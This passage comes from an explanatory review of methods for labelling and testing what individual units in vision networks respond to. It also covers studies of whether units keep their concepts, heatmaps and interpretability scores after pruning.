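r = mean of [(a − mean of a) × (c − mean of c)] / (SD of a × SD of c)
```

Here a is the activation, c is the probability that the image contains the concept, and SD is the standard deviation. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because all six images show animals, so c never varies. A probe set needs images both with and without the concept.

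### Generating images of the label

Free-text labels often have no matching dataset. *CoSy* solves this problem by making the images:

1. Give the label to an image generator and produce a set of images, for example 50.
2. Run these images and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and average the unit's feature map for each image.
3. Compare the two sets of activations.

The comparison uses two scores. One is the AUC, calculated as in INVERT, with the generated images as positive examples and the control images as negative ones. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

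```
MAD = (mean for generated images − mean for control images)
      / SD of the control activations
```

Suppose the activations are those from the INVERT example, with 5 and 3 for the generated images and 4, 1 and 0 for the control images. The AUC is again 0.83. The means are 4 and 1.67, and the standard deviation of the control activations is 2.08, so the MAD is 1.12. MAD keeps growing as the gap between the means widens, even after AUC has reached its maximum of 1.

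Kopf and colleagues tested the scores on output units, whose correct labels are the class names. In four networks, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. The MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for the correct names and close to 0 for the random ones. The units responded slightly more strongly to generated images than to photographs of the same class.

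A right label is easier to tell from a random label than from a nearly right one. Generated pictures of dogs would activate the "pet" unit as much as pictures of pets in general, so "dog" could also reach an AUC of 1. If a unit is polysemantic, a label that names any one of its meanings may score high.

A label can also score low on *CoSy* because the image generator fails to depict it. MILAN's labels did little better than chance, with an average AUC between 0.44 and 0.65, but some of them, such as "white areas" or "nothing", would be hard for any generator to draw. Scores were also generally lower for early layers, where units tend to respond to simple patterns that are hard to put into words. This makes *CoSy* less suitable for judging the edge and texture filters that some pruning criteria remove first.

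### Removing the concept from an image

Another test is to edit the labelled concept out of a photograph and measure how far the unit's activation falls. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this for some of LINE's labels, using a generative model meant to leave the rest of the scene unchanged. In a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, removing a volcano or a steam train brought the corresponding unit's activation close to zero. Removing or altering a barometer lowered the activation of a third unit.

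Removing the labeled object from an image can expose a confound that isn't apparent from the images that activate the unit most. If a unit is labeled "cat" but responds to cartons, removing the cat and leaving the carton should change its activation very little.

Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the editing model sometimes leaves the object in the picture or adds artifacts elsewhere. It is then unclear whether the label or the edit is wrong. One control would be to remove a different object of similar size from the same photograph. If the activation falls just as far, the result is little evidence about the label. Editing also cannot reveal a second meaning that does not appear in the chosen photographs.

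### Testing the tests

Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 ways of scoring labels with two simple tests. Both start from a unit with a known label and a list of the images that contain the concept. The missing labels test removes a random half of the images from the list, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds random other images until the list has doubled, which makes the concept too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. The researchers rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and counted any drop of more than 0.001 as a fall.

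The tests covered real units in vision and language models and simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units in every test. The table gives results for the real units.

| Score | Falls with labels missing | Falls with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
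| AUC, as in INVERT and *CoSy* | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, half of the images chosen for high activation | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, all images | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Cosine similarity also passed, but adding a constant to all of a unit's activations can change the similarity considerably.

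Most failures come from concepts that are rare in the images. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a wheel and the unit is active for exactly those 10. If the list wrongly marks ten more images as wheels, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.99, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. If the list instead omits five of the wheel images, IoU again falls to 0.5, but AUC falls only from 1 to about 0.998, because the unit is inactive for almost all the other images.

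Missing labels are hard to avoid when a test uses generated images. *CoSy* counts every control photograph as a negative example, even if it shows the concept. These errors barely affect AUC, which makes it practical for this purpose but also insensitive to labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combining the two into an F1 score.

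A second experiment tested, on units with known concepts, whether each score ranked right labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, the version of AUC used in *CoSy* 0.76, mean activation difference 0.70 and recall 0.67. Correlation is therefore a good default. But passing the two tests is only a minimum requirement, and a score that passes both can still lead to a wrong label if the list of concepts is poor.

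Oikarinen and colleagues advise testing a label on different images from those used to find it. Otherwise, a label that fits only the peculiarities of the first set can look better than it is.

### Would other probe images give the same label?

Yan and colleagues measure how much a label depends on the probe images with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method:

1. Draw a new probe set of the same size at random from the original one, allowing images to repeat.
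2. Label the unit using the new set.
3. Repeat this many times (100 in their experiments) and count how often each label appears.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a list until together they account for a chosen share of the runs, such as 95%.

If 100 runs give "bird" 70 times, "feather" 20 times and "nest" 10 times, the list includes all three labels because the first two cover only 90 runs. The network processes each original image only once, so 100 repetitions added about 30% to CLIP-Dissect's running time in one test.

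On ResNet-50, Network Dissection was more stable than CLIP-Dissect, but the result differed for other networks.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the most frequent label, Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Runs with the most frequent label, CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Labels needed to cover 90% of runs, Network Dissection | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |
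| Labels needed to cover 90% of runs, CLIP-Dissect | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection may be more stable because it uses the location of the response. The ConvNeXt result shows that this advantage does not hold for every network.

The size of the probe set also matters. With sets of different sizes, CLIP-Dissect labelled the same ResNet-50 unit "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles". For AUC, Yan and colleagues give a margin of error that depends on how common the concept is:

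```
margin = √( ln(2/δ) / (2 × ρ × (1 − ρ) × n) )
```

Here n is the number of images, ρ is the share that contain the concept, and δ is the accepted risk that the true error exceeds the margin. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.045 for a concept that appears in a tenth of the images. For a concept that appears in one image in a thousand, it is 0.43, which makes the score almost useless. These margins are for one concept at a time, and searching a large vocabulary widens them.

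A label can stay the same across resampled probe sets and still be wrong. Yan and colleagues can guarantee a minimum probability that the list contains the right concept, but only if the vocabulary includes that concept and its true score is higher than that of every other concept. If every carton in the probe set holds a cat, so will every carton in a resampled set, and a unit that detects cartons may be labelled "cat" each time.

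The list is still useful for comparing a network before and after pruning. If the dense network's list for a unit is "bird", "feather" and "nest", a change in the unit's label from "bird" to "feather" after pruning is only weak evidence that the unit now encodes something else.

### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

One can also test a unit without naming it. In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced a task in which people see images that activate a unit most and images that activate it least. They then choose which of two new images activates the unit more strongly. Someone guessing would be right half the time.

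*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) applied this task to 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. More capable networks were not necessarily easier to interpret. Experiments at this scale are expensive, so researchers looked for a way to automate them. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used image similarity to choose between the two new images, comparing each with the nine images that activate the unit most.

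Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), developed this idea into the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), also known as the Mechanistic Interpretability Score. It relies on DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgments of how similar two images look. For each new image q, the method calculates

```
Δ(q) = average similarity to the most activating images
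       − average similarity to the least activating images

p = σ( α × (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)) )
```

Here q⁺ is the new image that activates the unit more, and q⁻ is the other one. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how quickly p approaches these limits. The score is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the most activating images and 0.3 to the least activating ones, and q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1, and subtracting the second from the first gives 0.4. If α is 5, p is σ(5 × 0.4), or about 0.88.

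The MIS correlates closely with human scores, at 0.98 for whole networks and 0.80 for single units. Noise in the human scores limits any method to about 0.82 on single units. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the MIS to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and ran the human test on them. People did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard.

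However, a unit can have a high MIS without having learned anything useful. An untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch of training, then declined as accuracy improved. Across 835 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores. The MIS also does not use words, so it cannot confirm a particular label.

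The human task also has a weakness, because people can sometimes choose the right image without knowing what activates the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the most activating images with images from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about what activates it. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but people were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32. They could use the least activating images to work out what the unit did not respond to, and then choose the other image.

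This changes an earlier comparison between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had scored higher (83% against 80%), but ViT-B/32 exceeded its own baseline by more (over 26 points against 23). The MIS uses the least activating images in the same way, so it may share this bias. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly recommends comparing the predictions people make with an explanation to those they make without one.

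A person's confidence in a label is poor evidence that the label is right. Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with tasks that are harder to solve by elimination. Participants saw examples of what activated a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image or described it in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. For DINOv2, participants were the most confident in their descriptions, but they agreed with one another least and were the least accurate at clicking on the right place.

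### When synthesized images mislead

Early work on interpreting units relied heavily on feature visualizations, the images that activation maximization synthesizes. Borowski and colleagues included natural images as a simple baseline and found that these helped people predict a unit's response better than the synthesized images did.

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose feature visualizations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the units responded to ordinary images. They also found that unmodified networks process visualizations very differently from photographs. Even the image that excites a unit most can therefore be a poor guide to what the unit does on real images.

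Newer methods that adjust a generator's text prompt make more natural pictures, but these can still be hard to interpret. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that DiffExplainer often reached higher activations than LINE, but with images that contained uninterpretable visual noise. In their tests, Colin and colleagues show a synthesized image together with nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature is active.

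### Checking labels in a pruned network

Pruning can change the scale of a unit's activations without changing what the unit responds to. If all activations are halved, AUC and correlation stay the same, and so does CoSy's mean difference, because it is divided by the standard deviation. IoU also stays the same if researchers recalculate the threshold, as Network Dissection does. If they reuse the dense network's threshold, the unit might seem to have stopped responding. LINE's score, the plain average activation, would fall by half.

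Scores that ignore scale are better for comparing labels, but they do not show how weak a unit's activations have become, so researchers should report activation strength as well. Activation strength alone does not show how much the unit matters, because fine-tuning may have increased the weights applied to its output.

ReLU can also make AUC misleading, because a weakened unit may output exactly zero for most images. *CoSy*'s formula for AUC counts only the pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation, so a tie counts as a failure. Suppose the unit is active for 40% of the generated images and 10% of the control images, and that when both are active, each is equally likely to have the higher activation. The formula then gives 0.38, which looks worse than chance, while counting each tie as half gives 0.65. A dead unit would score 0 by the first method and 0.5 by the second.

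A unit that has lost most of its inputs may produce little more than noise, and most labelling methods will still give it a label. With 10,000 probe images, the correlation between random activations and a single unrelated word is typically about 0.01 in size. The best of 20,000 unrelated words would reach about 0.04 by chance. This is close to the average of 0.047 that Zaigrajew and colleagues measured for LINE's labels on real units, though they did not choose those labels by correlation. Researchers can measure the chance level by shuffling a unit's activations among the images and labelling it again. They can also test the label on new images, where a label that fits only by chance should fail.

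Pruning can raise a network's average MIS without making any remaining unit easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues exclude units with constant activations, so if pruning kills the units that were hardest to interpret, their low scores drop out of the average. This matters for von Rad and Seuffert's study of pruned GoogLeNets, which uses the MIS.

A unit without a good label may still encode something, such as a pattern that has no common name or part of a direction shared with many other units. Bouanani and colleagues report that only about 20% of units met the criteria for being explainable in FALCON, an earlier labelling method. Showing that a unit is empty would require other tests, such as checking that a decoder cannot read anything from it and that ablating it has no effect even when similar units are removed at the same time.

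## Do the units that survive pruning keep their meaning?

A unit that survives pruning may keep its concept, take on a different one or stop matching any concept that people can name. Frankle and Bau considered three possibilities for the network as a whole:

- Pruning makes little difference to interpretability until it also lowers accuracy.
- Pruning improves interpretability, because the surplus weights only obscured a simpler function.
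- Pruning reduces interpretability, because a smaller network has to compress its concepts into forms that are harder to recognise.

Their results, from 2019, favour the first possibility. Later studies used other measures, and some of them report changes at much lower sparsity.

### Counting interpretable units

Frankle and Bau trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and pruned it over many rounds, each time removing 20% of the remaining weights and resetting the rest to their values from early in training. They pruned individual weights, so every unit stayed in place. They applied Network Dissection to the 2,048 units in the network's last group of layers, where they expected to find detectors for objects and scenes. A unit counted as interpretable if its best IoU was above 0.05, a slightly stricter cutoff than the original 0.04. They ran the experiment three times with different random starting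 weights.

In all three runs, the number of interpretable units and the number of different concepts stayed level until 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined gradually. Accuracy followed almost the same course. It matched the dense network's down to 16.8% of the weights, was about one percentage point lower at 10%, and fell more steeply after that.

The paper's abstract gives a later limit, with more than 90% of the weights pruned rather than 83.2% (16.8% remaining). The two figures are compatible if the decline between them was very small, as Frankle and Bau describe it.

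Frankle and Bau also sorted the concepts by type for one of the three runs. Scenes and objects came and went more from round to round than simpler concepts, and they were more likely to disappear at extreme sparsity. Frankle and Bau suggest that losing these concepts may partly explain why accuracy falls.

A steady count of interpretable units does not show that the same units stayed interpretable. When Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet several times from different random weights, the networks had similar numbers of interpretable units and of concepts. But unit 17 in one network has no particular connection to unit 17 in another, so two networks can reach the same count with entirely different units.

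### Following each unit

Frankle and Bau therefore also compared each unit before and after pruning. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that were interpretable in the dense network were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still represented the same concept. Together, these figures imply that about 56% of the originally interpretable units kept their concept.

Of every 1,000 units that were interpretable in the dense network, about 560 kept their concept after pruning, 240 had a new one and 200 had none. The total number of interpretable units had fallen only slightly by then, so many other units must have become interpretable.

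The 80% figure is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. If 60% of all units in these layers were interpretable and retraining reassigned concepts at random, about 60% of the originally interpretable units would still be interpretable by chance. A unit is much less likely to get the same concept again by chance, because the units match many different concepts. The 70% figure is therefore better evidence of whether units keep their meaning.

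Both figures could also overstate the change. A unit whose IoU falls from 0.051 to 0.049 counts as lost, although it responds to almost the same things. Two labels can also have nearly equal scores for the same unit, as Yan and colleagues' resampling tests showed. Frankle and Bau used the same probe images throughout, but a slight change in such a unit can still switch its label.

### Why rewound units might keep their concepts

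It is surprising that more than half of the units kept their concepts, because rewinding leaves a network free to learn new ones.

Part of the explanation may be that units specialise early. In an AlexNet that Bau and colleagues trained to recognise scenes, detectors for objects and object parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the training set. They found no sign that units became texture detectors before becoming object detectors. The rewinding method that Frankle and Bau used took its ResNet-50 weights from epoch 6 of 90. If ResNet-50 develops at a similar pace, many units had already begun to specialise in a concept when retraining began.

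Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) offer a related explanation in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*. They pruned a ResNet-50 to 80% sparsity, rewound its weights to about the sixth epoch and retrained it. They then compared the original pruned network with this retrained network and with networks that had the same connections but started from new random weights.

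| Starting weights | Accuracy | Predictions that differ from the original pruned network's |
|---|---|---|
| Rewound to early training | 75.7% | 9.4% |
| New random values | 71.2% | 20.3% |

The weights of the rewound networks also ended up about five times closer to those of the original pruned network. Evci and colleagues then mixed the weights of two networks in varying proportions. Every mixture of the rewound and the original pruned network worked well, but mixtures with a randomly restarted network had a much higher loss. Evci and colleagues conclude that a rewound network mostly relearns the solution that pruning had already found.

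This makes it more plausible that a unit in a given position would return to its old role. But Evci and colleagues compared predictions and weights, not what single units respond to.

Frankle and Bau's experiment also lacks a control that would separate the effects of pruning from those of retraining. Rewinding a dense network to the same early point and training it again would show how many units change their labels without pruning. Such a control is needed because Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found that fine-tuning a vision transformer without pruning it changed most measures of its units about as much as pruning 70% of its weights did.

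### Interpretability scores in a pruned GoogLeNet

Von Rad and Seuffert used the Mechanistic Interpretability Score (MIS) instead of labels. It predicts how well people could tell from example images what activates a unit. They pruned GoogLeNet by removing single weights, whole filters, or a filter's incoming channels, the last of which they call connection sparsity. They then trained most of the networks for another 50 epochs.

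Across these networks, the correlation between pruning rate and average MIS was 0.092, so a linear relationship with pruning rate would account for less than 1% of the variation in average MIS (r² = 0.008).

A correlation this low does not rule out an effect. If light pruning raised the score and heavy pruning lowered it, the two effects could cancel out. GoogLeNet's score also had little room to rise. When Zimmermann and colleagues ranked 835 networks by average MIS, the averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. An average also cannot show whether each unit kept its concept, since a unit could switch from dogs to wheels without its score changing.

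The most puzzling result came from networks without further training. Some had high scores even though their accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Units can have a high MIS even when the network classifies poorly, because the MIS is measured one unit at a time and doesn't account for how the network uses each unit's output. Von Rad and Seuffert give the example of a network that mainly distinguishes colours. The images that most activate its "red" unit all look alike, so it is easy to predict which new image will activate the unit. But the network's classifications could still be close to random, because red alone cannot distinguish a fire engine from a strawberry.

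Zimmermann and colleagues similarly suggest that a network early in training can improve quickly by learning simple detectors that are weakly linked to certain classes, such as a blue detector that makes "fish" more likely. In their account, people find these detectors easy to understand, but training later replaces them with more complex ones.

Pruning could also ruin accuracy while leaving many units intact. If removing weights damaged the last few layers so badly that they combined their inputs wrongly, units in the earlier layers would still respond to edges, textures or wheels as before and keep their high scores. Von Rad and Seuffert did not test which of these explanations applies to their networks.

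They also found that the MIS was consistently low in the output layer, even though each unit there stands for a known class. In three pruned networks, the correlation between the network's accuracy on a class and the MIS of that class's unit was below 0.09. One possible reason is that the MIS depends on how similar images look, and pictures of the same class can look very different. Zimmermann and colleagues left the first and last layers out of their own comparison of networks.

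### Which concepts predict a class

Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, studied which concepts matter for a particular class. They used a ResNet-50 that identifies 200 species of bird and an Inception-V3 that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. They pruned 10% of the remaining weights per round with the lottery ticket procedure and analysed 15 stages, from the dense network to one with 23% of its weights remaining.

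At each stage they built a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, a simple classifier that has to base its decision on named concepts:

1. Run the images through the network and average each feature map, which gives one number per unit.
2. Train a small classifier for each concept, such as "grey breast", to detect it from these numbers. There were 108 concepts for birds and eight for skin lesions.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the class from the concept scores alone. The concepts with the highest weights count as the most important for that class.

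The most important concepts changed as pruning went on:

| Weights remaining | House sparrow | Malignant skin lesion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Grey breast, black upper parts, brown main colour | Blue-whitish veil, irregular streaks, regression structures |
| 90% | Grey breast, brown main colour, cone-shaped bill | Atypical pigment network, blue-whitish veil, irregular dots and globules |
| 72.9% | Cone-shaped bill, grey breast, grey nape | Irregular streaks, atypical pigment network, regression structures |
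| 23% | Grey breast, notched tail, cone-shaped bill | Atypical pigment network, typical pigment network, irregular streaks |

Ghosh and Batmanghelich point out that the dense network's three concepts for malignant lesions are clinically relevant, whereas a typical pigment network is not a sign of malignancy. They conclude that heavy pruning changes the network's representation, which may be why accuracy drops.

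Their main results list the top three concepts for each of ten species. Of the dense network's 30 concepts, 19 were still in the top three with 90% of the weights remaining, 12 with 72.9%, and 6 with 23%. Random lists drawn from 108 concepts would share fewer than one of the 30 on average, so even the most heavily pruned network kept some of the original pattern. The first and last lists for malignant lesions in the table share one concept, but this overlap means much less because two random lists of three from only eight concepts would share 1.1 on average.

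The early changes suggest that the method is unstable. More than a third of the top concepts for the ten species had changed after the first round, when the network still had 90% of its weights. Many concepts are near-synonyms for a given bird, such as "grey breast" and "grey underparts", so small differences in training could decide which one gets the higher weight. With 72.9% of the weights remaining, the top three concepts for the white pelican were a yellow belly, yellow underparts and a yellow main colour. Running the analysis several times on the unpruned network would show how much the top concepts vary without pruning.

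The networks also lost a lot of accuracy. On the birds, it fell from 84.8% to 48% with about 28% of the weights remaining, whereas Frankle and Bau's ResNet-50 kept its full ImageNet accuracy with even fewer weights. A change in concepts at this stage is therefore weak evidence about networks that stay accurate after pruning.

The concept-based classifier's accuracy on the birds fell only from 75.7% to 66%, which put it 18 percentage points ahead of the network itself at the end of that range. Ghosh and Batmanghelich suggest that pruning removed irrelevant components and left the network relying on the concepts. But the concept-based classifier uses only the pruned network's activations, so those activations must still have held enough information to identify two birds in three, and the network's final layer was not making full use of it. Much of the network's drop in accuracy may therefore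 reflect poor recovery after pruning rather than a loss of concepts.

The concept scores combine all the units in a layer, so the experiment cannot show what happened to any single unit. A concept could move from one set of units to another without changing the scores.

### Do heatmaps move away from the object?

Ghosh and Batmanghelich also compared heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map in a layer by how strongly it affects the score for a class, then adds the maps up. In the dense network, the heatmaps for several birds lay on the body. In the network pruned to about 23% of its weights, they also covered parts of the background. The comparison was made by eye on a handful of species.

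In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) measured the same thing on four networks trained on ImageNet, using photographs in which people had outlined the objects. Their first score is the share of a heatmap's total relevance that falls on the object. Their second is the share of the most relevant pixels that lie on the object, counting only as many pixels as the object covers. If an object covers 40 pixels and 30 of the 40 most relevant pixels lie on it, this score is 0.75.

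In the two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, both heatmap scores stayed stable or rose as pruning lowered accuracy. Each network also had a sparsity level at which accuracy and the heatmap scores improved together (15% for ResNet-18 and 25.8% for ResNet-50). The scores for the two transformers mostly fell along with accuracy, though some kinds of heatmap were stable. The vision transformer ViT-B/32 had no sparsity level at which accuracy and all the heatmap scores improved.

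A heatmap can stay on the object even when the network classifies it as something else. Cassano and colleagues show a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish, that the dense ResNet-50 misclassified as a sturgeon. As pruning went on, the prediction changed to a chameleon and then a Komodo dragon, and the heatmap concentrated on the scales and on a net in the picture. Relevance on the fish's scales counts in the network's favour, even though the network was using them as evidence of a reptile.

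The 2025 study by Suwal, Bhusal and colleagues, *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, tested heatmaps in a different way. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, pruned single weights and reset the survivors to their original random values before retraining. Accuracy barely changed:

| Weights removed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
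| Accuracy | 84.2% | 83.1% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 85.0% | 84.0% |

They made one set of heatmaps with plain gradients and another with integrated gradients. They measured how concentrated each heatmap was with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. In a four-pixel heatmap, relevances of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give an index of 0, and relevances of 0, 0, 0 and 4 give 0.75. The highest possible value approaches 1 as the number of pixels grows.

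Pruning made both kinds of heatmap more concentrated. The effect peaked at about 10% pruning for plain gradients and 20% for integrated gradients, then levelled off.

Suwal and colleagues also removed the most relevant pixels first, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. A faster fall indicates a better heatmap. Plain gradients did best by this measure at 20% pruning, and integrated gradients did best at 50% to 70%. However, the integrated-gradient heatmaps from the most heavily pruned networks looked noisier to the researchers.

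One possible explanation for the mismatch is that pruned networks are more fragile. If a pruned network loses accuracy faster whichever pixels are missing, its heatmaps will appear to improve even if they are no better. Zhang tested for this by removing pixels in random order and found that pruned vision transformers still lost confidence faster.

### Do concepts become mixed?

Suwal and colleagues make a more striking claim about concepts, which they identified using *CRAFT*, a method that finds concepts as directions in a layer's activations. They looked at the image crops that best represented each concept and report the results for one class, "parachute". The table lists the most important concept at each stage and its estimated influence on the output.

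| Weights removed | Most important concept | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Brightly coloured canopies against a blue sky | 0.50 |
| 10% | Small parachutes in a clear sky | 0.45 |
| 20% | Close-ups of canopies in several colours | 0.37 |
| 30% | Yellow canopies mixed with red and white patterns | 0.36 |
| 50% | Red sections of canopy and multicoloured parachutes | 0.32 |
| 70% | Suspension lines, stripes and yellow and blue canopies | 0.36 |

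The most important concept was always related to parachutes, but the others changed more. At 30% pruning, the second most important concept was water and shorelines, with an influence of 0.20, and less important ones included folds of green fabric and pieces of text. By 70%, most concepts other than the first were mixed or irrelevant. Suwal and colleagues conclude that heavy pruning forces different visual patterns into fewer directions, even though accuracy holds.

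That effect is plausible, since a network with fewer connections may have to share them among more patterns, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from one class in one small network, and Suwal and colleagues judged by eye how pure each concept was. They always asked *CRAFT* for ten concepts, and it has to return ten even if the class depends on only three or four, so the rest might be mixtures in any network. The dense network's less important concepts also included some that weren't about parachutes, such as patches of sky. A much better test would be to have several people rate the crops for all ten classes without knowing which network they came from.

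### Why the results seem to conflict

Frankle and Bau found no change in the number of interpretable units until 83% of the weights were gone, while Suwal and colleagues saw concepts mixing at 30%. Both results could be right, because they measured different things. Here is a made-up example with four units, a cutoff of 0.05 and the best-matching concept for each unit:

| Unit | Dense network | Pruned network |
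|---|---|---|
| A | Dog (IoU 0.20) | Dog (IoU 0.08) |
| B | Wheel (IoU 0.10) | Sky (IoU 0.10) |
| C | Grass (IoU 0.09) | None |
| D | None | Wheel (IoU 0.09) |

Three units are interpretable before pruning and three afterwards, so the count does not change. But comparing each unit's concept before and after pruning shows that only unit A kept the same one. Unit A is still labelled "dog", but its IoU has fallen by more than half. It may now respond to cats and carpets as well, which would be obvious to someone looking at the images that activate it most but would not affect the count or the comparison of concepts.

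Measures of a whole layer can miss even more. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) compares pruned networks with their originals using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same pairs of images produce similar activations in both networks. The score often stayed above 0.8 at 40% sparsity, while accuracy fell more steeply, especially in vision transformers. But rotating a layer's axes does not affect CKA in its usual form. The rotation that removed 80% of AlexNet's concepts in Bau and colleagues' experiment would have left the score at 1. A high CKA score is therefore no evidence that single units kept their meaning.

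The studies also differed in how they retrained their networks:

| Study | Network and images | Weights before retraining | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and Bau | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Reset to values from early training | Match between each unit and labelled concepts |
| Ghosh and Batmanghelich | ResNet-50, birds; Inception-V3, skin lesions | Reset to starting values | Concepts that predict a class; heatmaps |
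| Von Rad and Seuffert | GoogLeNet, ImageNet | Kept | Similarity of the images that activate each unit |
| Suwal and colleagues | ResNet-18, ten ImageNet classes | Reset to initial random values | Heatmaps; purity of concepts for one class |
| Cassano and colleagues | Two ResNets and two transformers, ImageNet | Kept | Share of the heatmap on the object |

The starting point for retraining could matter a great deal. Evci and colleagues showed that a ResNet-50 returns to its earlier solution when it is retrained from its weights at about epoch 6. They found the same for resetting to the initial random weights, but only in LeNet, a much smaller network. Nobody has shown that Suwal and colleagues' ResNet-18 returned to its earlier solution. If it did not, each of their pruned networks was in effect newly trained, and its concepts might have differed from the original's even without pruning.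 One could check this by training the unpruned ResNet-18 again from the same initial weights, with the images in a different order, and running *CRAFT* on both versions.

Frankle and Bau's result is the more reliable of the two because it covers 2,048 units and three training runs and uses a fixed rule for what counts as a concept. It is good evidence that pruning single weights can leave the number of interpretable units unchanged as long as accuracy holds. It is weaker evidence about individual units, since more than four in ten lost or changed their concept by 89% sparsity and there was no unpruned control. It also does not test whether the concepts became less pure, because a unit needs an IoU of only 0.05 to count.

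### When pruning removes whole units

These findings mostly come from pruning individual weights. Frankle and Bau expected that removing whole filters could have different effects. The network might lose concepts because it has fewer units to represent them. Or, if the removed filters were never needed, it might keep all its concepts and have a higher share of interpretable units.

Bau and colleagues' work on layer width offers some indirect evidence. They tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, replaced the fully connected layers with a simpler output, and trained the network from scratch. Its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than the standard network's, but it had many more interpretable units, which matched more distinct concepts. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few further concepts.

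In a very wide layer, then, many units may share their concept with another unit, and pruning could remove some of them without losing any concept. A layer of 256 units would have fewer duplicates. But pruning a wide network differs from training a narrow one, which can spread its concepts over its units as it learns. Pruning criteria such as filter magnitude don't measure which concept a unit responds to, so they may remove the only unit that responds to a particular concept.

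Von Rad and Seuffert removed whole filters from GoogLeNet and found no clear relationship between the pruning rate and the MIS either. But an average over the remaining units cannot show which concepts pruning removed.

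## What did the removed parts encode?

The most direct way to find out what a filter contributed is to remove it and record which images the network then gets wrong. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, did this with the filters of AlexNet. They define a filter's importance as the accuracy that the network loses without it, and call this the classification accuracy reduction (CAR). A second index counts only the images of one class:

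```
CAR(i)   = accuracy of the network − accuracy without filter i
CAR_c(i) = accuracy on class c − accuracy on class c without filter i
```

If removing a filter lowers accuracy from 57.0% to 56.8%, its CAR is 0.2 percentage points. Both indices can be negative, because a network sometimes does better without a filter. To prune a layer, the method removes the filter with the lowest CAR, recalculates CAR for the remaining filters, and repeats. This took 72 hours for the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer.

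The class index helps identify a filter's role. For one filter in the fifth layer, the classes that lost the most accuracy when it was removed included "steep arch bridge" and "soup bowl", while "mailbag" and "altar" were among those that depended on it least. Arches and bowls share a smooth elliptical curve, which also appears in the nine image patches that activate the filter most. Another filter mattered most for classes with shapes like an insect or a bird's head, and a third for long objects such as the oboe and the banjo.

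This is better evidence than a label based on top-activating images alone, because it shows that the network uses what the filter responds to. But someone still has to guess what the classes have in common, and the index is noisy for single classes. With 25 test images per class, for example, one changed prediction moves a class's accuracy by four percentage points, and accuracy on some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes will move that much by chance.

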